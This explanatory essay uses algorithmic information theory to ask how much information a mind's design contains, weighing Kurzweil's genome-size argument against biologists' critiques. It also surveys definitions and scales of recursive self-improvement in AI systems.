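# Whether intelligent systems can redesign themselves, and how much information a design requires

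## What a short design is, and what it means for a system to redesign itself

Self-redesign means that a system changes its own design, or makes a successor with a changed design. People often redesign tools and machines, but it is much less clear whether a mind, biological or artificial, could redesign itself, and whether it could then do it again and do it better. Part of the argument depends on how much there is to redesign. The human genome, the DNA that a fertilised egg starts with, fits in less than a gigabyte. A list of every connection in an adult human brain would fill hundreds of terabytes, hundreds of thousands of times more.

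Some writers take the small number to mean that the design of a mind is compact enough for someone, perhaps the mind itself, to understand and improve. Others think the number measures the wrong thing, or that self-improvement has limits unrelated to the design's size. Both sides use a few terms, mostly from computer science, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them with one another.

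### Bits and shortest programs

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a byte is eight bits. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits, and a human genome has roughly three billion letters. The figure for the brain comes from a cruder count, which records the cell that each of perhaps a hundred trillion connections leads to. Both figures give the length of a plain list, which can be far longer than it has to be.

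The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer. For a string of bits x and a computer U,

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where p ranges over all programs that print x and then stop. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that it applies to an individual object, taken as it is, with no assumption about a population or a probability distribution behind it. That makes it a natural measure for something like one genome or one brain.

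*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) illustrates the measure with the digits of pi and with coin tosses. Written out, a million decimal digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits. But a program of a few lines can compute them, and the only part that depends on the number of digits is the number 1,000,000 itself, which takes 20 bits. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For a million fair tosses, the chance that any program saves more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. The digits of pi look as patternless as the tosses, so one can't judge the length of the shortest program by inspecting the output.

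The definition mentions a fixed computer, and one might worry that the answer depends on which computer. It does, within a limit. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a string x by at most a fixed amount. Their proof uses a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. A LISP program for x can consist of a Java compiler followed by the shortest Java program for x, so the shortest LISP program is longer than the Java one by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction. The compiler's length doesn't depend on x, so it hardly matters for very long strings.

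For a single object of modest size, the choice of machine can matter a lot. Grünwald and Vitányi concede that stating the complexity of one particular string is "not very meaningful" by itself. *Un metodo estable para la evaluacion de la complejidad algoritmica* (2011) makes the same point about short strings, where the machine-dependent constant outweighs the quantity being measured, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, an ordinary computer could be given an extra rule that makes it print the full wiring of a particular brain whenever the program is the single bit 1. On that machine the brain has a complexity of one bit, but only because the machine already contains the wiring, so this isn't evidence that brains are simple. The example is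 artificial, but a short program always needs something to read it, and a genome is read by a living cell, which is itself complicated.

### Describing, running and finding

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not how long the program takes to run or how hard it was to find.

A program that plays perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end fits on a few pages, but no computer that anyone knows how to build could finish running it from the opening position. By contrast, the shortest program that prints the million coin tosses is about as long as the tosses themselves but runs in an instant.

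Finding a short program is a separate problem, and it has no general solution, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an arbitrary string x. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces this to the halting problem. To be sure of the shortest program, one would have to run all the candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can distinguish those from the slow ones. One can still approach K(x) from above, because any program that prints x is at least K(x) long. But Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the general procedure for doing so is excessively slow, and that one usually can't tell whether the best program found so far is any good.

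File compressors such as gzip give a quick and useful upper bound on the length of a file's shortest description, but the bound can be far too high. Gzip shrinks a million digits of pi stored as text to about half their original size, because each digit takes up 8 bits as text but can be encoded in about 3.3. People can write a program of a few lines that generates the same digits because they know the digits come from pi.

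A short program can still take a long search to find. There are 2^800 strings of 100 bytes, a number with 241 digits, and every further bit doubles the count. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a brute-force way for software to improve itself, based on a search procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The method goes through all possible source code up to some size limit and selects code that can be proved to be an improvement. In theory, it will find a better program if one exists within the limit, but Yampolskiy judges it computationally infeasible in practice, even though the search procedure is itself a short program. A search with some guidance can do far better than a blind one, and evolution did produce brains. The length of a design doesn't tell us how much guidance a search for it would need, or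 where that guidance would come from.

### Brains and networks

A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, and nearly every cell in the body carries a copy. Some stretches, called genes, carry the instructions for proteins and other working molecules. Much of the rest has no such role, though parts of it help control when and where genes act, a process called gene regulation. Proteins made from one gene attach to the DNA near other genes and turn their activity up or down, which is how a liver cell and a brain cell come to differ despite having the same DNA. In an embryo, regulation proceeds through a long sequence of steps in which cells also signal to their neighbours, so what a gene does depends on where the cell is and what has already happened to it.

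A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their sum is large enough, sends an electrical pulse along a fibre. A synapse is the junction where a neuron passes its signal on. A typical neuron in the human brain has thousands of synapses. Their strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of what learning physically is. A connectome is the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Researchers have mapped the connectome of a small roundworm, but nobody has mapped a human's.

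The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it can at most supply rules for growing them. This constraint is called the genomic bottleneck.

Design information is the number of bits needed to specify how to build a system before it learns anything. Capacity is the number of bits the finished system can hold, for instance in the pattern and strength of its connections. Alan Turing made this distinction in 1950, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, when he guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He could only hope that the mechanism was small. A thicker notebook has more capacity but takes hardly any more information to design. The figure of hundreds of terabytes refers to capacity.

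The Kolmogorov complexity of one particular adult brain is a third quantity. That brain contains traces of a lifetime's experience. It also contains the results of chance during growth, which, like the coin tosses, no short program can reproduce. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to encode an object in two parts, one for its structure and one for its randomness. The structural part would include the brain's design, but also any regularities the brain has learned from the world, so the split alone doesn't isolate the design.

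Artificial neural networks raise the same issue in a form that is easier to inspect. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions or more. The training recipe is the code, data choices and settings that produce the weights. Rerunning the recipe with the same data and the same random numbers, on hardware that behaves the same way each time, produces the same weights. So the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can't exceed that of the recipe, the data and the random numbers together by more than a constant. The code may be short, but the data for a large model run to terabytes of text, and it isn't obvious whether to count them as part of the design. The recipe is only loosely comparable to a genome, and the weights to a connectome, because a network usually starts from random weights and gets almost everything from its data, whereas many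 animals can walk or feed within hours of birth, using wiring they had before they saw anything.

### What a system changes when it improves itself

Learning is the most modest kind of change. When a child learns to read, the strengths of many synapses change, but the genome and the rules by which synapses change stay the same. Software agents built on language models often learn without any change to the model's weights. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) calls methods "experience-level" when an agent rewrites its own prompts, memories and playbooks.

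A system can also change its own code. For current agents this usually means changing the harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools and organises its work. *SelfImprove-Bench* counts changes to tools, workflows and executable code as a separate, "harness-level" kind of improvement. Systems vary in how much of themselves they change. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write, test and repair programs for a simulated robot, basing each version on the previous one and the record of its performance. They note that the recursion applies only to the robot programs, while the model's weights, its prompts and its way of diagnosing faults stayed fixed.

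Building a successor goes further. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as the idea that an AI system designs and creates a better one, which designs and creates an even better one, and so on. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explains "recursive" using family trees. To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same question about them, and keep going. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't require a single program to rewrite itself.

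Repeated improvement is recursive in the strict sense only if each version is better both at its tasks and at producing the next version. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The intelligence explosion is the further idea that such a process would speed up until it left human ability far behind. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) offers a workable test for recursive improvement. A system makes a capability-level update when it gets better at its tasks by running its existing search or practice routine. It makes a meta-level update when it changes the routine itself, for example the routine's objective, update rule or criterion for selecting candidates, and keeps that change for later rounds.

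All of this assumes that someone or something can tell a better version from a worse one. A verifier is a test that does this from outside the system proposing the new versions. Zittrain notes that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", in which case descendants a few generations later could be very different from the original system.

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The looser kind has been going on for years. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Fully autonomous self-improvement had not happened when the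 article appeared.

### Two scales of self-improvement

Yampolskiy's taxonomy has three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program alters its own code without getting any better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In weak self-improvement, a program tunes itself while its basic algorithm stays much the same, and the gains soon shrink. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, run on its own source code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. He offers these numbers as an illustration and reports no experiment. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement would let a system replace its algorithm with a fundamentally different one, several times over, with each version better at optimising its successors. Engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more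 memory would not, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself.

Yampolskiy also separates direct improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect improvement, in which people and machines make them together. In 2015 he considered strong self-improvement purely theoretical. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is still indirect improvement.

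*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint posted on 10 September 2026, uses a newer scale that ranks systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by how the work is divided between people and the system. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels, systems at higher levels increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually systems improve the way they improve. Bai and colleagues place their robot work on what appears to be the same scale. They report that their system carries out improvements, chooses strategies and acquires experience, which they equate with the first three levels. They don't claim that it reaches the fifth, where a system improves the way it improves.

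A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. It might run its whole improvement loop without human help and still get only the shrinking gains of Yampolskiy's weak level, while a mixed team of people and machines might replace one algorithm after another. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

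## The view that the brain's design is compact and open to redesign

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain has little mechanism in it, and hoped there was so little that "something like it can be easily programmed". He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Turing had no figure for the size of the mechanism. Later writers know the size of the genome, and some of them think it supports an argument that the mechanism is as small as Turing hoped.

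The best known of them is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology. He never set the argument out in numbered steps, but it's easier to judge that way. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. Whatever a brain's structure owes to inheritance has to pass through the genome, so the genome limits how much information the innate design can contain.
2. The human genome is small. It takes less than a gigabyte as a plain list, and perhaps a few tens of millions of bytes after compression.
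3. People grow from this genome and, with an ordinary upbringing, become intelligent. So a small design for a mind that learns exists.
4. People can understand a design that small, or find one like it by searching.
5. Whoever has such a design in hand can improve it. So people can redesign minds, and so can machines that are as capable as people.

### The steps that follow by logic

The first three steps come close to a proof. Suppose a computer could in principle simulate the growth of an embryo. Its program would need the genome, g, and a description of everything else that shapes a brain before birth, m, which includes the machinery of the fertilised egg and the chemistry that acts on it. The program needn't list the chance events of growth, because normal development tolerates them and a short random-number routine can supply some of the usual kind. It would then print a newborn brain,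 B, that matches no actual baby's cell for cell but works like one. Leaving out small bookkeeping terms,

K(B) ≤ K(g) + K(m).

Any lossless compression of the genome, meaning one from which a computer can restore the original exactly, gives an upper limit on K(g), and so does the plain list. With either limit, the design is far smaller than the wiring diagram, as long as m is also small.

The size of m is an empirical question. The biologist P. Z. Myers attacks the argument at about this point. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he denies that the genome encodes the brain's design at all, because the brain takes shape through interactions among developing cells.

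Step 3 is also weaker than it sounds. The game developer John Carmack, who founded a company to work on human-level AI, called humanity an "existence proof" in Dallas Innovates' 2023 interview *John Carmack's 'Different Path' to Artificial General Intelligence*. People do prove that a small genome can give rise to a mind that runs at a useful speed in living tissue, but for computers the inequality limits only a program's length, not its running time. A program that simulated an embryo molecule by molecule might be short and still never finish on any machine anyone could build.

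### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil estimated how much information the genome contains in 2001, when he replied to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who doubted his forecasts, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He gave other versions of the estimate at a conference whose talks appeared in Partisan Review (2002) and in two talks, Kurzweil (2006) and Kurzweil (2007). He repeated the argument in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as Ganapati reported for *Wired* in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. He starts from a raw genome of about 800 million bytes.

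| Year | Source | Whole genome after compression | Share for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Edge | 23 million bytes | no figure |
| 2002 | Partisan Review | 23 million bytes | about 12 million bytes |
| 2006 | Kurzweil | 30 to 100 million bytes | no figure |
| 2007 | Kurzweil | 50 to 100 million bytes | no figure |
| 2010 | Ganapati | about 50 million bytes | 25 million bytes |

Kurzweil's 2002 figure of 12 million bytes is about half his 2001 figure of 23 million, because he assigns half of the genome's information to the brain. His later figures are larger because he assumes less compression, 16 to 1 in 2010 compared with about 30 to 1 in 2002. His usual example of compressible information is a repeated sequence called Alu. He says the human genome has 300,000 copies of it, but it has more than a million. In 2007 he said that his total included junk DNA, since it affects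 how genes act, and that may be why the number went up.

The figure of one half is a guess. Michael Nielsen discusses the argument in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks. He uses the same fraction for a related estimate and admits that nobody knows the right one. The uncertainty hardly matters for steps 1 to 3, because even if the whole uncompressed genome were used to specify the brain, the design would still contain far less information than the wiring.

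At the 2010 conference Kurzweil also converted the 25 million bytes into "a million lines of code", or 25 bytes a line. According to Ganapati, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. Carmack starts from a larger figure, about 40 megabytes, which would come to 1.6 million lines at Kurzweil's rate. But he expects human-level AI to take only a few tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. He bases this lower number partly on his view that the genome isn't tightly coded, and partly on AI systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3, whose core code he put at thousands of lines. Kurzweil and Carmack therefore accept nearly the same premise about DNA but disagree by a factor of thirty or more about the length of the program.

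Kurzweil explains how so little DNA can produce so large a brain by saying that the genome specifies processes. In a given region, the genome sets a pattern of connections and some constraints, chance determines the rest, and experience then organises the result. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture produced by repeating a six-character formula. The comparison fits the brain's growth only up to a point, because the picture contains no information beyond the formula and the chosen resolution, whereas an adult brain also contains information added by chance and experience.

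Kurzweil applies the claim only to the brain before learning. He told the 2010 audience that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until someone trained it. He uses the genome count to answer people who think the design must be as complicated as the finished organ, not as a method for reverse-engineering the brain. In his reply to Lanier, he expected researchers to do that by modelling hundreds of brain regions and combining what they learned.

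### Repeated modules

Kurzweil's second argument starts from the brain's anatomy. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons, and its trillions of connections look disorganized. In his summary, the instructions for building it are to make four types of neuron, arrange them into a module, repeat the module ten billion times, and vary each copy at random within certain limits. He thinks these instructions take a few tens of thousands of bytes, although in 2006 he had said a few thousand. Repeating the module adds almost nothing to this count, because the number ten billion fits in 34 bits.

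He says much the same about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where he finds "massive redundancy" in the connections. In a second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but objects that no two of its neurons are alike, and that the differences matter and aren't in the genome. Kurzweil can accept that the genome doesn't specify the differences, because if so, they come from chance or experience and don't add to the design information. But if they matter, an array of identical copies won't work, and an engineer has to learn what kind of variation a working brain needs.

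The module argument supports step 4 more strongly than the size of the genome does, because someone who has worked out one module has worked out most of the array. Kurzweil also said that by 2006 researchers had detailed models of about two dozen brain regions. Lloyd Watts had built a software model of some fifteen regions of the auditory system. In hearing tests, it gave results close to those of human listeners, and it could pick out one voice from background noise. Kurzweil conceded that such tests don't show that a model is perfect.

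In the Partisan Review talk, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he also said that the brain consists of hundreds of regions, each with its own neurons, ways of connecting them and principles of operation. The two dozen regions modelled are a small part of that, and researchers may well have modelled the easier ones first. If 300 regions took 50,000 bytes each, the total would be 15 million bytes, close to his figures from the genome. But the cerebellum is unusually regular, and other regions could easily need more. In the same talk he described a detailed model of the whole brain within twenty-five years, or by 2027, as a conservative scenario.

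### Whether intelligence has simple principles

A design of 25 million bytes could consist of a few general principles plus a great deal of fine-tuning, or of thousands of unrelated tricks. The first would be much easier to understand. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) consider which of these intelligence is more like, without relying on the genome. They call intelligence intelligible to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics. At the other extreme they place Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's "swiss army knife" view that human intelligence is a collection of special solutions to the problems our ancestors faced.

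Salamon and colleagues note that some general-purpose learning programs fit easily in 100 lines of Python code. One such method, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then predicts the next piece of data by a weighted vote of these programs. With infinite computing power, and as the data grow without limit, such a learner predicts any source at least as well as any computable method.

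A related algorithm that Marcus Hutter published in 2002 needs only finite computing power. For any problem in a given class, it finds and runs a nearly optimal method, taking at most about five times the shortest running time that anyone could prove for that class, plus a fixed start-up time that is impractically long. Salamon and colleagues concede that results like these don't show whether any equally general learner could run on realistic hardware, or whether it would be simple if it did.

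A hundred lines of code come to a few thousand bytes, thousands of times less than Kurzweil's figure for the brain. One possible reason for the gap is that most of the brain's design information goes into making learning fast and efficient enough for an animal. These shortcuts might well be special tricks, and if so, the 100-line learning programs would be little evidence of how intelligible a brain is.

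The paper's other theoretical point is that no learner beats every other in all possible worlds. David Wolpert and William Macready proved results of this kind, the No Free Lunch theorems. A learner that does well on many tasks must exploit regularities those tasks share. So if general intelligence has simple principles, that is partly because the world also has simple principles.

The paper also argues from evolution. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution should produce cleverer animals by adding more copies of existing brain structures. If it isn't, each gain should require new special-purpose parts, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which favours the first possibility. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their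 relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to reach from a simple nervous system.

Some of the paper's other evidence counts against this view, and some is mixed. The first nervous systems may have needed a rare coincidence, which we would observe however rare it was, since we wouldn't exist otherwise. People are good at seeing and finding their way but bad at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if their general ability largely reuses specialised skills. AI research up to 2010 advanced sometimes through general methods and sometimes through special tricks. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" suggests that intelligence is relatively intelligible, and they call it extremely preliminary.

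Nielsen reaches a similar position from different evidence. He describes an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. That cortex developed groups of cells that responded to visual orientation, arranged in a map like that of an ordinary visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in a common way, but Nielsen points out that the tests covered only crude vision.

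Nielsen also considers the opposing case, that the brain relies on many separate mechanisms. Some behaviours occur in every human culture, and particular functions depend on brain areas that are in much the same place in everyone. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky concluded that intelligence comes from a large society of simple and very different processes: "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen isn't persuaded, because different regions could still arise from shared principles, much as planets and comets move differently under the same gravity. That possibility leaves the question open, but it isn't evidence that such principles exist.

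He admits that he favors a simple algorithm mainly because optimism is valuable in research, but he doesn't believe that a program of up to a thousand lines will ever achieve artificial intelligence. His view is consistent with both Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines and Kurzweil's estimate of a million.

### From small to understandable

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Kurzweil uses it to answer the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wondered whether our brains might fall just short of what it takes to understand themselves. A cleverer brain might not help, because it would also be more complex and so harder to understand. Kurzweil replies that the design takes only 30 to 100 million bytes and that "we are able to understand the methods that it encodes". The small size does weaken Hofstadter's worry, because a brain could have room for a description of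 its own design if that design is far smaller than the brain's capacity. But the size of the design isn't evidence that we can understand its methods, so that claim needs separate support.

Kurzweil and Nielsen both use comparisons to connect the size of the brain's design to whether people could understand it. Kurzweil says repeatedly that the compressed genome is smaller than Microsoft Word. Nielsen uses the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees to estimate that 125 million bits describe what is distinctive about the human brain, about as much information as thirty copies of the King James Bible. He thinks a group of specialists could grasp that much together, even if no single person could. But Word and the Bible, unlike the genome, were written by people in languages that other people can read.

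Short rules can also be very hard to understand. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it's even, and triples it and adds one if it's odd. Mathematicians spent more than eighty years without settling whether repeating this rule leads every starting number to 1. Finding a small design by searching, the other half of step 4, is difficult because the number of candidates doubles with every added bit. So the step needs evidence specific to brains and learning programs. The models of single brain regions provide a little, and they came from studying brains rather than from reading DNA.

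Step 5 requires a further assumption, since someone can understand how a design works without seeing how to improve it. Salamon and colleagues connect this step to how intelligible AI design is. The more intelligible it is, the larger the advantage they expect superhuman AI systems to have over people in designing still more powerful ones, and the more sudden they expect growth beyond the human level to be. If it is less intelligible, they expect gradual development that relies on opaque methods and on heuristics copied from the brain.

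## The view that a genome is not a design one can read or rewrite

Critics of Kurzweil's argument accept his count of the letters in the human genome but object to calling the genome a design. An engineer can read a design to learn how something works, and can change it in one place and predict the result. The critics argue that DNA allows neither, because it acts only through proteins, cells and the conditions around them.

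### What a gene's sequence leaves out

Myers was answering a press report of Kurzweil's 2010 talk. He describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools plus conditional logic, meaning the regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the genome for the program. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he writes, and he considers the program to be the organism's whole course of development.

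One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It is a chain of 184 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. At three DNA letters per amino acid, the chain takes 138 bytes to encode, and Myers says Kurzweil would compress it to about 12. The 12 is unfair, since Kurzweil's savings come largely from repeated sequences, which are few in a single gene, but the example works just as well with 138. RHEB activates one group of proteins, which promotes the production of new protein in response to nutrients and growth signals, and inhibits a second group. Overall, it regulates how much cells multiply. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others, and Myers doubts that anyone could have worked it out from the 138 bytes.

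He predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, although part of the problem has become easier. In 2010 he listed protein folding, the way a protein chain takes on its shape, as unsolved. Late in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. But knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to work out everything it does in a living cell.

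Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes newer models that work directly on DNA, such as Evo 2 and AlphaGenome. Biologists use them to predict how differences in sequence affect biological processes and traits. The article calls this approach a black box that won't satisfy people who want to understand the genome, and expresses doubt that the genome suits it. Still, someone who could reliably predict the effect of a change could make useful changes without understanding them. These models therefore weaken the claim that nobody can rewrite a genome more than the claim that nobody can read one.

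Kurzweil replied that Myers didn't understand his argument, which was based on information theory. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answers that a seed of information can start a process and later interactions then add more information, so the size of the seed doesn't limit how complex the process can become. He compares Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and games take little information to create, when even a perfect emulator of the chip wouldn't include a game such as *Halo: Reach*.

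The comparison works against anyone who thinks an adult mind fits in the genome. Kurzweil's claim is about the brain before learning, which is more like the chip with nothing installed. For that brain, it matters where the added information comes from. If a fixed procedure f turns x into f(x), then apart from a small constant

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f).

Interactions among the parts can't add more information than the rules of interaction contain. Any further information has to come from chance or from outside, and Myers doesn't show that either supplies much of the design.

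Myers also had objections that don't depend on information theory. He complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much of the brain researchers already understood, which left his claims of exponential progress without a baseline, and had not explained how the reverse engineering would be done. Myers expected "a long hard slog" in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

### Input that a brain needs

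The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He found Myers too harsh, and agreed with Kurzweil that computer models of the brain are progressing and will eventually succeed, and that some technologies improve exponentially. Kurzweil's example was the project to sequence the human genome, which sped up and finished early. But Novella noted that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to sequence than the first. In speech recognition, Kurzweil's own specialty, each small gain in accuracy took much more work than the one before. Novella thought modeling the brain would be more like speech recognition.

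Novella is closer to Myers on what the genome's size implies. He says there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs use against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language. Like Myers, he thinks the differences between repeated modules matter. The primary visual cortex does contain a grid of neurons that corresponds to the visual field, but he considers this the easiest case. Nobody knew at the time how a pattern of connections in the higher regions amounts to a word.

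Novella's examples show that a brain needs input, but they don't show that the input contains much of the design. A kitten and a child in the same room receive much the same light, but the kitten grows a cat's visual cortex and the child a human's. Still, a genome needn't encode what a brain can learn from light, gravity and speech. An engineer with the complete innate design would therefore have to supply the kind of body and surroundings it relies on, which makes the design less useful on its own but no larger.

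### Growth without shortcuts

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist in Berlin who studies how genes wire the fruit fly's brain, accepts more of Kurzweil's premise than Myers does. In his 2021 book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he agrees that the genome contains the information required to make a brain, but denies that anyone can get from the genome to a brain without growth, which takes time and energy.

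TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* quotes Hiesinger's account of growth, in which a cell activates parts of the genome at each step and the products change which parts can become active next. Some steps are possible only once. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, a podcast interview, he compares the genome to a book that nobody can simply open at page 255. To reach that page, a cell needs a strange combination of perhaps 30 proteins, which would hardly ever occur together by accident, so earlier growth has to produce it.

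Hiesinger also says that a gigabyte of genome can produce far more than a gigabyte of information through growth. This is consistent with the inequality above, because by "information" he means the length of a full description of the finished wiring, not of the shortest program for it. He is arguing against AI researchers who think a gigabyte is too little to matter, and that intelligence must therefore come almost entirely from learning. He replies that a spider doesn't learn to weave its web.

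He disagrees with Kurzweil about whether anyone can predict the result. One of his examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet with the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Because of the halting problem, no general method can determine in advance whether a given starting row will ever produce a given pattern.

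But this result rules out only a method that works for every starting row, and some rows may still be easy to predict. The Game of Life is a similar system on a two-dimensional grid. One of its patterns, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so one can work out without running the system that on an otherwise empty grid it will move 250,000 squares diagonally in a million steps. Growing brains may have similar regularities. Development repeatedly produces much the same brain although molecules move about at random, which it couldn't do if every molecular detail affected the outcome.

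### Wiring in the fly's eye

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 750 facets, each with a lens and eight light-sensing cells. Six of these cells point in slightly different directions, so they detect light from different spots. Since the eye is curved, six cells, one in each of six neighbouring facets, point at the same spot. Their fibres end in the same cluster in the brain layer below, where their signals combine. The fibres from each facet therefore have to fan out to six clusters, and they do this before the fly has seen anything.

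Hiesinger's group filmed the growing tips of the fibres in living pupae, and in 2015 reported a computer model in which three simple rules were enough to guide the fibres to their targets. First, the fibres form a regular scaffold. Then the tips all extend at the same time, each at an angle and speed that depend on which of the six positions its cell has in the facet. Finally, the tips stop where they converge on a target. These rules require neither a list of destinations for the roughly 4,500 fibres nor a chemical label matching each fibre to its target. The same rules would work for an eye with more facets.

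The researchers found these rules by watching fibres grow and couldn't have read them from the DNA, which supports Hiesinger and Myers's view of how people come to understand a brain. The case also supports Kurzweil's claim that short rules can build large circuits. It counts against "no shortcuts" in the strict sense, because the model reproduced the wiring without simulating the genes. But the fly's eye is unusually regular, so these results may not extend to other circuits.

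Similarly, Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*, simulated the growth of a small piece of cortex from a single precursor cell. They gave the cell a simplified gene network that controlled how cells divided, specialised, moved, and grew fibres and synapses. The cells formed a "winner-take-all" circuit, in which neurons compete and the most active ones suppress the rest.

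*Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain table of the mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but says this overestimates the information needed, because such a table could also describe many wirings that growth could never produce. Simple codes might account for local branching, but long pathways between distant regions need something like a coordinate system. The paper proposes that the cells' family tree provides one. As cells divide, relatives end up near each other with similar patterns of gene activity, and growing fibres can follow the resulting gradients.

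### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) begin by comparing the genome to a blueprint, a program and a recipe. Stretches of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. In Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint*, Mitchell calls the blueprint idea "a sort of neo-preformation", after the old belief that embryos contain tiny finished animals. A program is a better comparison because development goes through steps in a regular order. But biologists still need to explain those steps, and it doesn't follow that the genome contains a matching list of instructions. A recipe is closer still, since it doesn't spell out the chemistry of baking, but Mitchell and Cheney think the comparison explains too little about the mechanism.

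They prefer to compare the genome with part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that is narrow in the middle. When the network is trained on pictures of horses, its first half, the encoder, reduces each picture to a short set of numbers called latent variables, and its second half, the decoder, expands them into a picture again. Because the middle is narrow, the network keeps mainly what horses have in common, and slightly different numbers produce pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the cells of the growing embryo are the decoder. No single gene has to represent a part of the brain, just as no single latent variable has to represent the mane.

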